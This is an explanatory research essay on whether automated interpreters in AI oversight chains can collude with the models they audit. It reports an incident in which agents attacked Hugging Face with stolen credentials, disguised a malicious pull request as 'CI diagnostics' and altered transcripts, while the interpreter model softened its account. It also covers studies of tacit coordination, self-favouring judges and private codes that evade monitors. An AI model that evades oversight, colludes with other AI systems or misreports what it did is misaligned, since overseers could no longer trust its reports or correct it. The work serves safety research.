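# Designing AI oversight chains in which automated interpreters cannot collude with the models they audit

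## What is an oversight chain, and what counts as collusion in it?

An oversight chain is the sequence of models, tools and people through which evidence about an AI system reaches a human decision-maker. For example, an AI agent works on a company's code overnight, another AI model reads the record of what the agent did and writes a half-page summary, and in the morning an engineer reads the summary and decides whether the agent may continue. The agent is the audited model, and the model that wrote the summary is the interpreter. The engineer never sees most of the record, so the decision relies on the interpreter's summary.

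Chains like this are now common. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards, and AI models help with all three. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) places such monitors in AI companies, third-party organisations and governments. The monitor is often closely related to the model it monitors. According to monika_j and Hobbhahn's *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents working inside the developers, and developers often build these monitors from their own internal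 models.

Oversight chains use automated interpreters because there is too much material for people to review. A million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) comes to roughly 750,000 words, or some fifty hours of reading. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that investigators of this year's Hugging Face incident faced about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. Model internals are even harder to review by hand. GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards, has 307,200 neurons, too many for a team of people to study one at a time. Automation has also become cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that having a model label 1.5 million of GPT-2's internal features would cost between $1,300 and $8,500, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

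### Three kinds of interpreter

Feature labellers describe individual parts of a network. A neuron in a language model produces a number for each token the model reads, and the number is high when the token matches what the neuron responds to. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to re-express the network's internal state as a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. They hope that each feature means one thing. The labeller is given passages marked with a neuron's or feature's numbers and writes a phrase such as "words about ships". People and programs then use the phrase and rarely go back to the passages.

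Activation readers take a whole activation, the list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one point in its processing, and turn it into prose. Activation oracles, for instance, are models trained to answer questions about an activation. Natural language autoencoders (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*) pair a model that describes an activation with one that rebuilds the activation from the description.

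Transcript readers look at an agent's actions (its tool calls and their outputs), its chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts), or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). They do not examine the model's internals.

The audited model has more influence over some of this evidence than over the rest. It writes most of a transcript itself, so it could leave a signal there for the interpreter. A feature labeller sees how the network responds to passages someone else chose, so the audited model has much less influence over that evidence. The more obvious worry there is that two interpreters will collude with each other, because feature labelling usually involves at least two.

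### Explain, simulate, score

The standard method for labelling features comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). It tests whether a label is good without having a person check it. One model, the explainer, sees passages with a neuron's activity marked on each token and writes a label. A simulator model then gets the label and some passages without the activity marked, and predicts the activity token by token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

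*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes one version in detail. The researchers cut 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text, recorded a feature's activity on every token and rescaled it to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They showed GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the strongest activity, and it wrote a label for the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the label to predict the activity on five other fragments with strong activity and five random ones.

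A made-up case with one six-token fragment shows the arithmetic.

| | The | ferry | left | the | harbour | early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Predicted from the label "boats and harbours" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Predicted from the label "words about timing" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

To score "boats and harbours", we subtract each row's average (3 in both cases) from its entries, multiply the two rows together token by token, and add up the products to get 72. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two rows' summed squares, √(54 × 108), which is about 76.4. The score is 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. "Words about timing" scores −0.15, slightly below the 0 that a useless explanation would get.

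Bills and colleagues at OpenAI released labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The vast majority of the labels scored poorly, and just over 1,000 neurons had a label scoring at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) add in *Automated Interpretability* that scores fell steeply as the network under study grew. Bills and colleagues used correlation as a compromise because the test they regarded as the gold standard took too much compute to run widely. That test replaced the real numbers in the network with the simulator's predictions and measured how much the network's output changed.

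Simulation is still in use, alongside variants that need less compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced tasks in which the scorer only has to distinguish passages that activate a feature from passages that do not. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) keeps simulation as one of four metrics and attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in the pipeline. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) includes a control scorer trained with the explanation left blank, to measure how much of a score can come from the test passages alone.

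The calculation compares only two rows of numbers and ignores what the label means to a human reader, which is an important gap for oversight. Suppose the explainer wrote "flowers" to mean boats, and the simulator read it that way. The simulator would make the same predictions and the score would still be 0.94, but a person reading the label would be wrong about the neuron. Bills and colleagues worried about steganography, which is hiding a message in text that looks ordinary to an outsider. Atkinson and Feucht recount that Bills's team checked that people also preferred the labels that scored well. That is reassuring about the models of 2023, but nobody had trained those models to raise the score together.

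### Four ways a chain can mislead

Economists and lawyers mostly use "collusion" to mean secret cooperation at someone else's expense, with price-fixing as the usual example. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines AI collusion more loosely, as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. This definition doesn't require intent, which is hard to ascribe to simple systems. It also doesn't require the systems to begin as competitors, as price-fixers do, because they might share an undesirable aim from the start. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) discusses a definition on which agents collude when they act to benefit jointly at a victim's expense, and finds that researchers disagree about whether the definition should include intent.

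In an oversight chain, it is more practical to define collusion by its effect on the overseer, who can sometimes find out that a report was misleading but can rarely establish what a model intended or gained. Collusion is joint behaviour by the interpreter and the audited model that misleads the overseer, through agreement or silent coordination. This includes using a private code learned in training, at least when it misleads the overseer, even if neither model has anything like a plan. A blind spot shared by both models is not collusion, although it does the same damage.

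Most people picture collusion as deliberate agreement, in which the models exchange messages, openly or in disguise, or follow a common instruction, and the interpreter omits or alters what it found. Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025), in *Deceptive Automated Interpretability*, showed that interpreters told to mislabel features could mislead a model reviewing their work.

People often coordinate without exchanging messages. Two strangers asked to pick the same number between 1 and 100 would match only one time in 100 if they chose at random, yet they often succeed because they both pick 1, 50 or 100. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on coordination puzzles that researchers had earlier given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham.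 The models often matched or beat the human players, though they did clearly worse on the Nottingham questions, where the obvious answer tended to depend on culture. Models from the same family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups. More reasoning did not help; one model would write a long rationale and then pick the first option on the list. The ability therefore seems to come more from shared habits than from strategy, which is roughly what one would expect of models with a common origin.

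Copies can also coordinate by reasoning about how similar they are. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the partner gets 0. A player who treats the partner's choice as independent defects. But if the player thinks that the partner would make the same switch from cooperation to defection with probability *b*, defecting yields 1 with probability *b* and 5 otherwise. That averages 5 − 4*b*, so cooperating is at least as good once *b* reaches one half. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this calculation and reports tests of nine models, in which each was told how similar it was to its partner, from 0 to 100%. Six of the nine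 went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, most completing the change between 60% and 80%. As the stated similarity rose, their written reasoning relied more on the idea that similar players make the same choice.

In an audit, copies of a model that tend to cover for one another would all benefit, without exchanging messages to arrange it. The evidence for this tendency is indirect, because the games involved no deception and the prompt supplied the similarity score, whereas a real interpreter would have to detect the similarity itself. The tendency is also not universal. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most, 70% of the time, at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%. Still, six of the nine models showed it, which is a large share for a behavior long treated as a philosophical curiosity.

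Two models have a shared blind spot when they learned from similar data and get the same thing wrong. The interpreter then passes the audited model's mistake because it would have made the same one, without any coordination between them. If an agent overlooks one security flaw in ten and its reviewer independently overlooks one in ten, one flaw in a hundred gets past both. If they overlook the same flaws, one in ten gets past, as many as with no reviewer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that model judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. One Qwen judge passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was right more often on a multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. Goel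 and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

A private code can develop when training rewards two models for a joint result. The "flowers" example above is such a code, and training that rewarded only the correlation would not penalize it. Natural language autoencoders train both halves towards one score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective does not require the text to be readable, though their tests found little evidence of a code.

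Plain error is different from all of these. An interpreter is often wrong because the task is hard, the label too short or the evidence thin, with no connection to the audited model. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether GPT-2 neurons fired on all and only the text covered by their GPT-4 labels, and whether changing a neuron changed the network's behaviour as its label implied. Even the most confident labels had high error rates and little causal effect. Independent errors follow no shared pattern, so an unrelated interpreter, or the same one with more evidence, will tend to expose them. But adding interpreters from the same family does little to correct a blind spot they share, and may make silent coordination easier to sustain.

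### What "cannot collude" could mean

"Cannot collude" can mean that collusion is impossible, that it doesn't benefit the colluders, or that the overseer would probably catch it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) surveys how human institutions deal with cartels, and its material fits these three meanings fairly well.

Making collusion impossible requires removing the means to collude. Regulators rarely achieve this, but they change the rules to make coordination hard, as when the European Commission had container shipping lines stop publishing non-binding plans for future prices. Designers of an oversight chain can similarly close the channels between the models, or use an interpreter too simple to carry out a deception. Closing channels works against agreement but does much less against copies that reason alike, since,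 as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes, two systems' decisions can line up through a common cause without any communication.

Making collusion unprofitable means setting rewards and penalties so that models gain more from honest reporting than from collusion. If a cover-up earns a reward of 10 and the overseer catches one in four, a penalty above 40 for each one caught is enough in theory. This can work on simple learning systems. Idowu and colleagues describe simulated pricing algorithms whose collusion dropped towards zero as the penalty for above-average prices rose. With language models, it is less clear who bears the penalty. A developer can retrain a penalized model slightly and release it under a new name, and it is nearly impossible to prove that a model coordinated on purpose rather than by accident. Models much more capable than their overseer may also find an arrangement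 that the designer of the incentives never considered. Penalties also can't deter blind spots, because models don't choose to have them.

Being likely to be caught is the weakest of these guarantees and the easiest to measure. An overseer can plant misleading reports and count how many the chain catches, and how often it raises a false alarm over an honest one. Checking a report against a known answer works whatever made the report wrong, so it covers blind spots and ordinary errors as well as collusion. Other detectors are narrower. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) replays one agent's messages to a stand-in for its partner and looks for signs that the real partner responds more to their exact wording than the stand-in does, which would suggest a hidden code. The method explicitly excludes codes carried by meaning and collusion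 that needs no messages, so two like-minded copies could collude without hiding anything in their wording and still pass.

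## Do AI readers side with the models they read?

In August 2026, outside investigators published a study of a serious AI incident. They used an OpenAI model for most of the reading and reported that it tended to interpret events the way the agents in the transcripts did. This is one case with no control group, but the interpreter, the audited models and the harm were all real. Controlled experiments help narrow down the possible causes of the slant.

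### The Hugging Face investigation

The 1,300 transcripts that Hall and Thompson describe come from this incident. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. Many tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to post messages to one another. Roughly 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked.

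For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could not read all the text in that time, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, to read most of it. The reading used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which cover the fees for running a model through a developer's interface. OpenAI provided the credits free.

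About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol, and nearly all the others were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model. As the interpreter, Sol was therefore reading its own copies some of the time and a model from the same developer the rest of the time. OpenAI redacted details of the research model's training, so it is unclear how closely the two models resemble each other.

The investigators also had Sol run twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them. In each sweep, Sol went through every transcript in stretches, listed the most relevant entries, explained what was happening in them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another Sol agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample, and wrote up general conclusions and the most noteworthy anecdotes. Sol's written analysis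 ran to well over a thousand pages. The investigators read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves, but Sol had usually picked out those parts.

So the same model chose the evidence, decided how much it mattered and put it into words. If Sol tended to excuse something at the first step, no later step used an unrelated model that could have detected this.

METR found that Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. The investigators worried that its anecdotes and summaries gave too charitable a picture of the agents' reasoning and deception. They also worried that Sol had made the agents' activities look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

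Their main example is a pull request, a proposal to change the code in a shared repository. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious draft to a private Hugging Face repository. It made the draft look like routine maintenance by titling it "Draft: CI diagnostics" and describing it as temporary network diagnostics. The Sol agent that wrote up the episode did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive, and the investigators judged its account substantially misleading. When they asked another Sol agent to review the behaviour, it replied that the first account might have *overstated* the problem, because the submitting agent had approval from the other agents on the message board and, as far as it knew, might also have had the repository owner's.

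The other agents on the board were its accomplices, so their approval did not excuse what it did. The second opinion also made the account less accurate, which is a bad sign for any design that relies on asking the same model twice. The investigators did not see either reader tell an outright lie, and had no specific evidence that either had deliberately played down the episode.

In a smaller and less clear example, one agent considered a way of loading code that would look less suspicious. A Sol reader argued that this wasn't very concerning, since the context suggested the agent had an automatic filter in mind and not a person. That may well be right, but the reader leans towards innocent explanations, so someone who hasn't opened the transcript can't tell whether this one is correct or only reflects that tendency.

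One of the investigation's more reassuring findings came from Sol's sweeps, which suggested that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. A charitable reader would tend to report this whether or not it was true. The finding has some separate support, since OpenAI's researchers had formed the same impression and their own monitoring for severe deception had found nothing notable by then. METR says the sweeps can't rule out stronger examples, especially if there were only a few.

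The investigators also say that their work was not robust to deception by its AI readers. Models sometimes lie, and Sol had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be out of bounds. They add that reading these transcripts might have made Sol more likely to think of colluding with other agents. They noticed no specific lie, but weren't confident they would have. The agents had also altered parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, and an early sweep for deception missed the changes.

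Many of the problems were ordinary errors with no obvious connection to sympathy. A Sol agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft figure, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. When the investigators tried to identify the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, they found three of those agents in the transcripts they then had. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more carefully and found six. The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

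The case can't show why Sol read so charitably. Sol may have done so because it is related to the agents. It may also have picked up the agent's framing from the transcript, as any summariser might, because the chain of thought gives the agent's view of events and its reasons for acting. All the readers that METR describes were OpenAI models, so there is no unrelated reader to compare them with.

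### Judging one's own work in the same conversation

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of user and assistant turns, and it treats the text in the assistant turns as its own, even if it didn't write it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model judges an action differently depending on which kind of turn it appears in.

The study compared three ways of having a model rate an action. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation. In the previous-turn arrangement, the action appeared in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn arrangement, the model produced the action and rated it in one reply. The study also separately varied whether the rating model had actually produced the action.

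The experiments covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one task, models wrote patches (small changes to a program) for real software problems and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The researchers checked the patches by running the software's tests. In another task, the code contained hidden comments meant to get the model to write something insecure. The other main tasks were a computer-use task with phishing emails and fake warnings, and an office scenario in which an assistant could leak confidential documents.

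The clearest figures come from GPT-5's ratings of its own patches. In the baseline, where it saw the patches fresh, its ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one, so GPT-5 would misorder about one pair in a hundred. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patches appeared in its own previous turn and to 0.89 when it had just written them in the same turn, which means about eight and eleven misordered pairs in a hundred.

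The loss came mostly from bad patches. GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of working ones, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. Inflated ratings are worst on bad patches because they may let those patches through, while a higher score for a good patch changes little. In one of the security settings, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that had implemented the hidden instructions.

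Individual ratings sometimes shifted much more. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline, but at 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Letting a model reason more did not consistently help.

Telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference. Khullar and colleagues tried prompts that named the model itself as the author, named another model, or named nobody. For any given model, the average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The structure of the conversation mattered more. Moving the action into a new conversation therefore largely solves the problem, while deleting the author's name does little to help.

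Developers may skip that step because a follow-up question is simpler to build and cheaper to run, since the system can reuse computation it has already done on the conversation. They may also miss the damage if they test a self-monitor only on other models' work. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the arrangements that presented the patches as its own.

For oversight chains, this result mainly concerns self-review. It applies directly when a developer asks an agent, in the same conversation, whether what it just did was safe. An interpreter that reads another agent's record in a fresh context is in the baseline condition, where the ratings were good. Sol was reading records from other runs, so self-attribution probably explains little of what METR saw. Some doubt remains, because models also shifted their ratings in the phishing scenarios, where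 none of them had produced the action. Khullar and colleagues also used short tasks rather than long sessions with many turns, and could study the most serious misbehaviour only in a limited way.

Khullar and colleagues describe the result as a collusion-like failure in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. Investigators therefore can't treat a monitor's leniency toward its own actions as proof of scheming, or assume that a monitor is fair because they have ruled scheming out.

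### Preferring one's own answers

A fresh context doesn't remove every reason for favouritism, because a model's writing has a recognisable style and reflects what the model considers a good answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) measured this favouritism in eight recent models, two each from OpenAI (including GPT-5.6 Sol), Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked, then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one.

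The main measure compares how different judges ranked the same answer. If Sol ranks its own answer third and the seven other judges rank it fourth on average, the bias is one place. Because every judge ranks the same text, writing better answers doesn't raise a model's bias score.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The preference persisted when the researchers removed the scoring criteria and asked the models to judge only overall quality. Showing the models' names reduced it by about a tenth of a place. In a second test, where the models played doctors in simulated consultations, the average bias was 0.53 to 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

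The method controls for quality, but it doesn't show what the judges were responding to. A model may recognise its own style. It may also apply the same standard when writing and judging answers, which would produce the same numbers without any recognition. And if it holds a mistaken medical belief, it will include the mistake in its answer and fail to mark it down as a judge. This is a shared blind spot in the sense used earlier, and it may be the most worrying of the three possibilities for an overseer.

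*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) makes a strong case that earlier studies mistook poor judging for self-preference. Those studies often measured how much a judge favoured its own answer when that answer was wrong. But a model that got a question wrong is probably also bad at recognising the right answer. If it simply guesses, it will pick its own wrong answer about half the time, which looks like favouritism, but it would pick any other model's wrong answer just as often.

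As a control, they took each question the judge got wrong, found another model that had also got it wrong, and asked the judge again with that model's answer in place of its own. How often the judge votes for the other model's wrong answer shows how poorly it judges in general, and only the excess votes for its own answer count as self-preference. They applied this control to repeats of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all.

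| Judge and test | Questions the judge got wrong | Vote for its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 145 | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 50 | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 58 | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, general knowledge | 50 | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

Across all the tests, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The table shows that the excess varied by subject and model size. Llama 3.3 70B had none in mathematics but a large excess in general knowledge, and bigger models tended to retain more of their measured self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues don't dispute that self-preference exists, but they argue that researchers have often attributed it to the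 wrong models.

This correction matters for measuring whether models favor their own work, but an overseer has to deal with all of an interpreter's errors, not just the excess from self-preference. Qwen 2.5 72B's figures imply that it gave other models' wrong answers roughly 43% of the vote on questions it had got wrong itself. An interpreter that weak would pass a lot of bad work from other models, so giving it a different model to audit would fix only the smaller part of the problem.

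The same criticism probably doesn't fully undermine the medical result. A judge that guesses pulls every answer towards the middle of the ranking, which helps weak answers but hurts strong ones. All eight judges in the medical study favoured their own answers, so guessing alone is an unlikely explanation. However, Ansari's team did not apply the swapped-author control, and their method wouldn't distinguish a model's preference for its own style from a mistaken belief that affects both its answer and its judgment. The models Roytburg's team tested were older, mainly Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and GPT-4, so their finding that 90% of the effect disappears may not hold for 2026 models.

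Own-answer studies apply to interpreters only when a copy of the audited model reads that model's output in a fresh context, as when Sol read the roughly 5% of agents that were Sol. For the other 95%, the question is whether a model favours related models.

### Preferring one's relatives

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. They used two model sizes from each family, and no judge rated its own text. For each of 194 prompts, each family's judge compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments in total.

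A judge's preference for its own model's answers doesn't by itself measure favouritism, because the answers also differ in quality. The Qwen judge preferred Qwen's answers to the other models' by 16 points, but the panel also rated Qwen's answers the best of the four, so a fair judge would prefer them too. The Yi judge looked almost perfectly neutral, but Yi's answers were the weakest, so its score could hide a preference for them.

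Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges scored the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4% on average. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while the others averaged 42.1%. Both families gained 7.6 points from their own judge. Gemma gained 8.4 points and Llama 3.4, and the average across the four families was 6.7.

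The researchers also checked whether the favoured answers might be better in ways the panel had missed. For a set of comparisons on which two human annotators had agreed, they added the human verdicts to their statistical model. The family effect didn't shrink. This check is useful but not decisive, because the annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of the items they labelled and could have missed smaller differences in quality.

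Familiarity seems to be involved in the family effect. A language model assigns a probability to each token it reads, and on average the judges found each token of a relative's answer about twice as probable as a token of an outsider's. When the researchers controlled for this difference, the family effect fell by 61%. They treat that figure as a description, not as proof of a cause. A familiarity explanation would fit Goel and colleagues' finding that judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. If familiarity does drive the preference, a judge can favor a relative's text without knowing who wrote it, so hiding the author's identity won't help.

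Inconsistency was a bigger problem for these judges than favouritism. They changed their choice of winner in 55.4% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places. The researchers averaged over both orders, which cancels a simple preference for the first answer, but it is hard to know how much we can infer about a current frontier model from a seven-point lift among judges this unstable.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) looked for family preference in ratings of answers from Llama, Qwen and Sarvam models and found none. The test measures how much more generous each judge is to an answer than people are, then compares that with the generosity of judges from other families. Suppose a Qwen judge scores the Qwen answer 0.3 above its average for the three answers to a question, while people score it 0.2 above theirs. The judge has been generous by 0.1. If judges from other families are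 also generous to that answer by 0.1, then something about it appeals to models in general, and the Qwen judge's 0.1 does not count as family preference.

The leftover was 0.028 standard deviations for Sarvam's answers, −0.035 for Qwen's and −0.008 for Llama's, with p-values of 0.58, 0.71 and 0.95. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance. The test used 405 items, and the p-values alone don't show how large a preference it could have detected. Still, the null result deserves some weight, because this test is the only one of these family comparisons that directly subtracts a human rating of the same answer.

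The two results may differ because the judges had different tasks. Awuni's judges had to pick a winner, so a slight family preference could decide a close contest. The judges in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* gave scores on set criteria, where the same preference might have little effect. But the studies also used different models and questions, so this explanation is a guess. Family preference probably exists in some settings and is usually modest, and developers should measure it in their own chains.

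The family comparisons are the experiments closest to an interpreter's usual work. The interpreter works in a separate conversation and reads text from another model with similar training. Sol read most of the Hugging Face transcripts under these conditions too.

### From marking answers to describing conduct

A specific question leaves a judge less room for its own preferences. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 scientific papers and had AI systems review them. Three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then decided whether each review had caught each error. The judges were told what each error was, so they only had to decide whether the review mentioned it, not whether the review was good. They agreed unanimously in the first round on 93.5% of 4,084 decisions. A bias that one judge has and the others lack can only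 appear where they disagree, which was in 6.5% of the decisions. That share could accommodate an effect as large as the one Awuni's team found, but it limits how large the effect could be, whereas an open question such as "was this agent behaving well?" sets no such limit.

In the same study, given the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. A developer who replaced GPT-5.5 with Gemini to avoid a family bias of seven points could lose almost fifty points of detection. Much of that gap came from the prompt, since detailed instructions raised Gemini to 37.3% and left GPT-5.5 almost unchanged. METR likewise got somewhat better results from Sol by adjusting its prompts. A reader from another family is worth using only if it is also good at the job, and a fair comparison needs instructions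 that suit each candidate.

The judges in the preference experiments ranked or scored finished answers, so none of the experiments measured what went wrong with the pull request. There, Sol had to decide what to mention and how to word it, and it described an attack without clearly saying it was one. A reader can do this while getting every fact right, and a count of votes or scores won't show it.

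The Hugging Face transcripts would allow a more direct test. Researchers could give the same episodes to capable models from several developers, with prompts tuned for each, and compare their descriptions with those of people who had read the episodes closely. If only OpenAI's models softened the account, the likely cause would be their relation to the agent, and the obvious remedy would be to use an interpreter from another developer. If every model softened it, the agent's own narration would be the more likely cause. Changing developers would then help much less, and it might be better to have one interpreter describe the agent's actions before any interpreter sees the agent's reasons for them.

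## Can two cooperating models drift into a private code?

An interpreter that reads activations is never given the agent's own account of its reasons, so it can't adopt that account as Sol did. But its descriptions can't be checked against a correct answer, because nobody knows in advance what an activation means. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) instead score a description by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it, and both models share that score. People read the descriptions only after one model has learned to write them for the other.

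### How an NLA works

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the method as using three copies of one language model. One is the audited model, which supplies activations and doesn't change during training. Another, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text, and the third, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Any private code would therefore develop between the verbaliser and the reconstructor, which together make up the interpreter. The audited model doesn't benefit from such a code and needn't take part in it.

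To explain an activation, the developers insert it into a prompt requesting a description, at the spot where the numbers for one word would normally go. The verbaliser responds with four or five short snippets. The reconstructor is a copy of the model with only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the snippets, and a final learned step turns its internal state at the end of the text into an estimate of the original activation.

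Call the original activation h and the guess ĥ. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖²: take the difference between the two lists at each position, square it and add up the results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first rescale every activation to length 1, so only its direction counts. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (the NLA's loss) / (the loss from always guessing the average activation)

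If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.40 and the NLA gives 0.12, the FVE is 1 − 0.12/0.40, or 0.70.

Two fresh copies can't start this exchange, because the verbaliser hasn't been trained to read an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with a warm start, in which the verbaliser learns to imitate summaries written by another model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The last item had to describe the very end of the passage. For a history text that breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude's list opens with the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbaliser learns to produce Claude's summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation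 from the summary. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude is given only the passage, so its summaries are guesses at what the activation encodes, and the researchers acknowledge that they introduce unknown biases into the explanations.

Training then continues with reinforcement learning, without the summaries. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several candidate descriptions, and the reconstructor guesses the activation from each one. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write the descriptions that led to better guesses. It also moves the reconstructor's guesses from those descriptions closer to the true activations, so the two models keep adapting to each other. Anthropic's NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 this way.

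The developers also subtract a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty from the verbaliser's reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes it as comparing the verbaliser's current next-token probabilities with those it had straight after the warm start. Suppose the warm-start verbaliser gave a word a 1% chance and the trained one is certain to write it. The penalty for that word is ln(1/0.01), about 4.6, multiplied by a weight the developers choose. Training will favour strange wording only if it improves the reconstruction by more than this penalty.

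### Why a good score permits false text

An NLA has the same gap that let "flowers" stand for boats in a feature label. If the verbaliser swaps "honest" and "deceptive" throughout, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading, the loss is exactly the same, but a person reading the text would believe the opposite of the truth. Any one-to-one replacement of texts that the reconstructor reverses also leaves the loss unchanged, even if the new texts are gibberish.

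Only the warm start and the KL penalty favour English. They protect whatever wording the verbaliser started with, so if "honest" and "deceptive" were already swapped in the starting summaries, the penalty would help to preserve the swap. The penalty is also tiny when the verbaliser chooses between words that were initially about equally likely. It barely penalises writing "Sarah" where the text had "Alice", which may partly explain why NLAs get so many details wrong.

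The reconstructor learns to guess well from whatever text it receives, and the verbaliser learns to write whatever text leads to good guesses. Both can do this perfectly and still mislead the human reader, even if neither is meant to.

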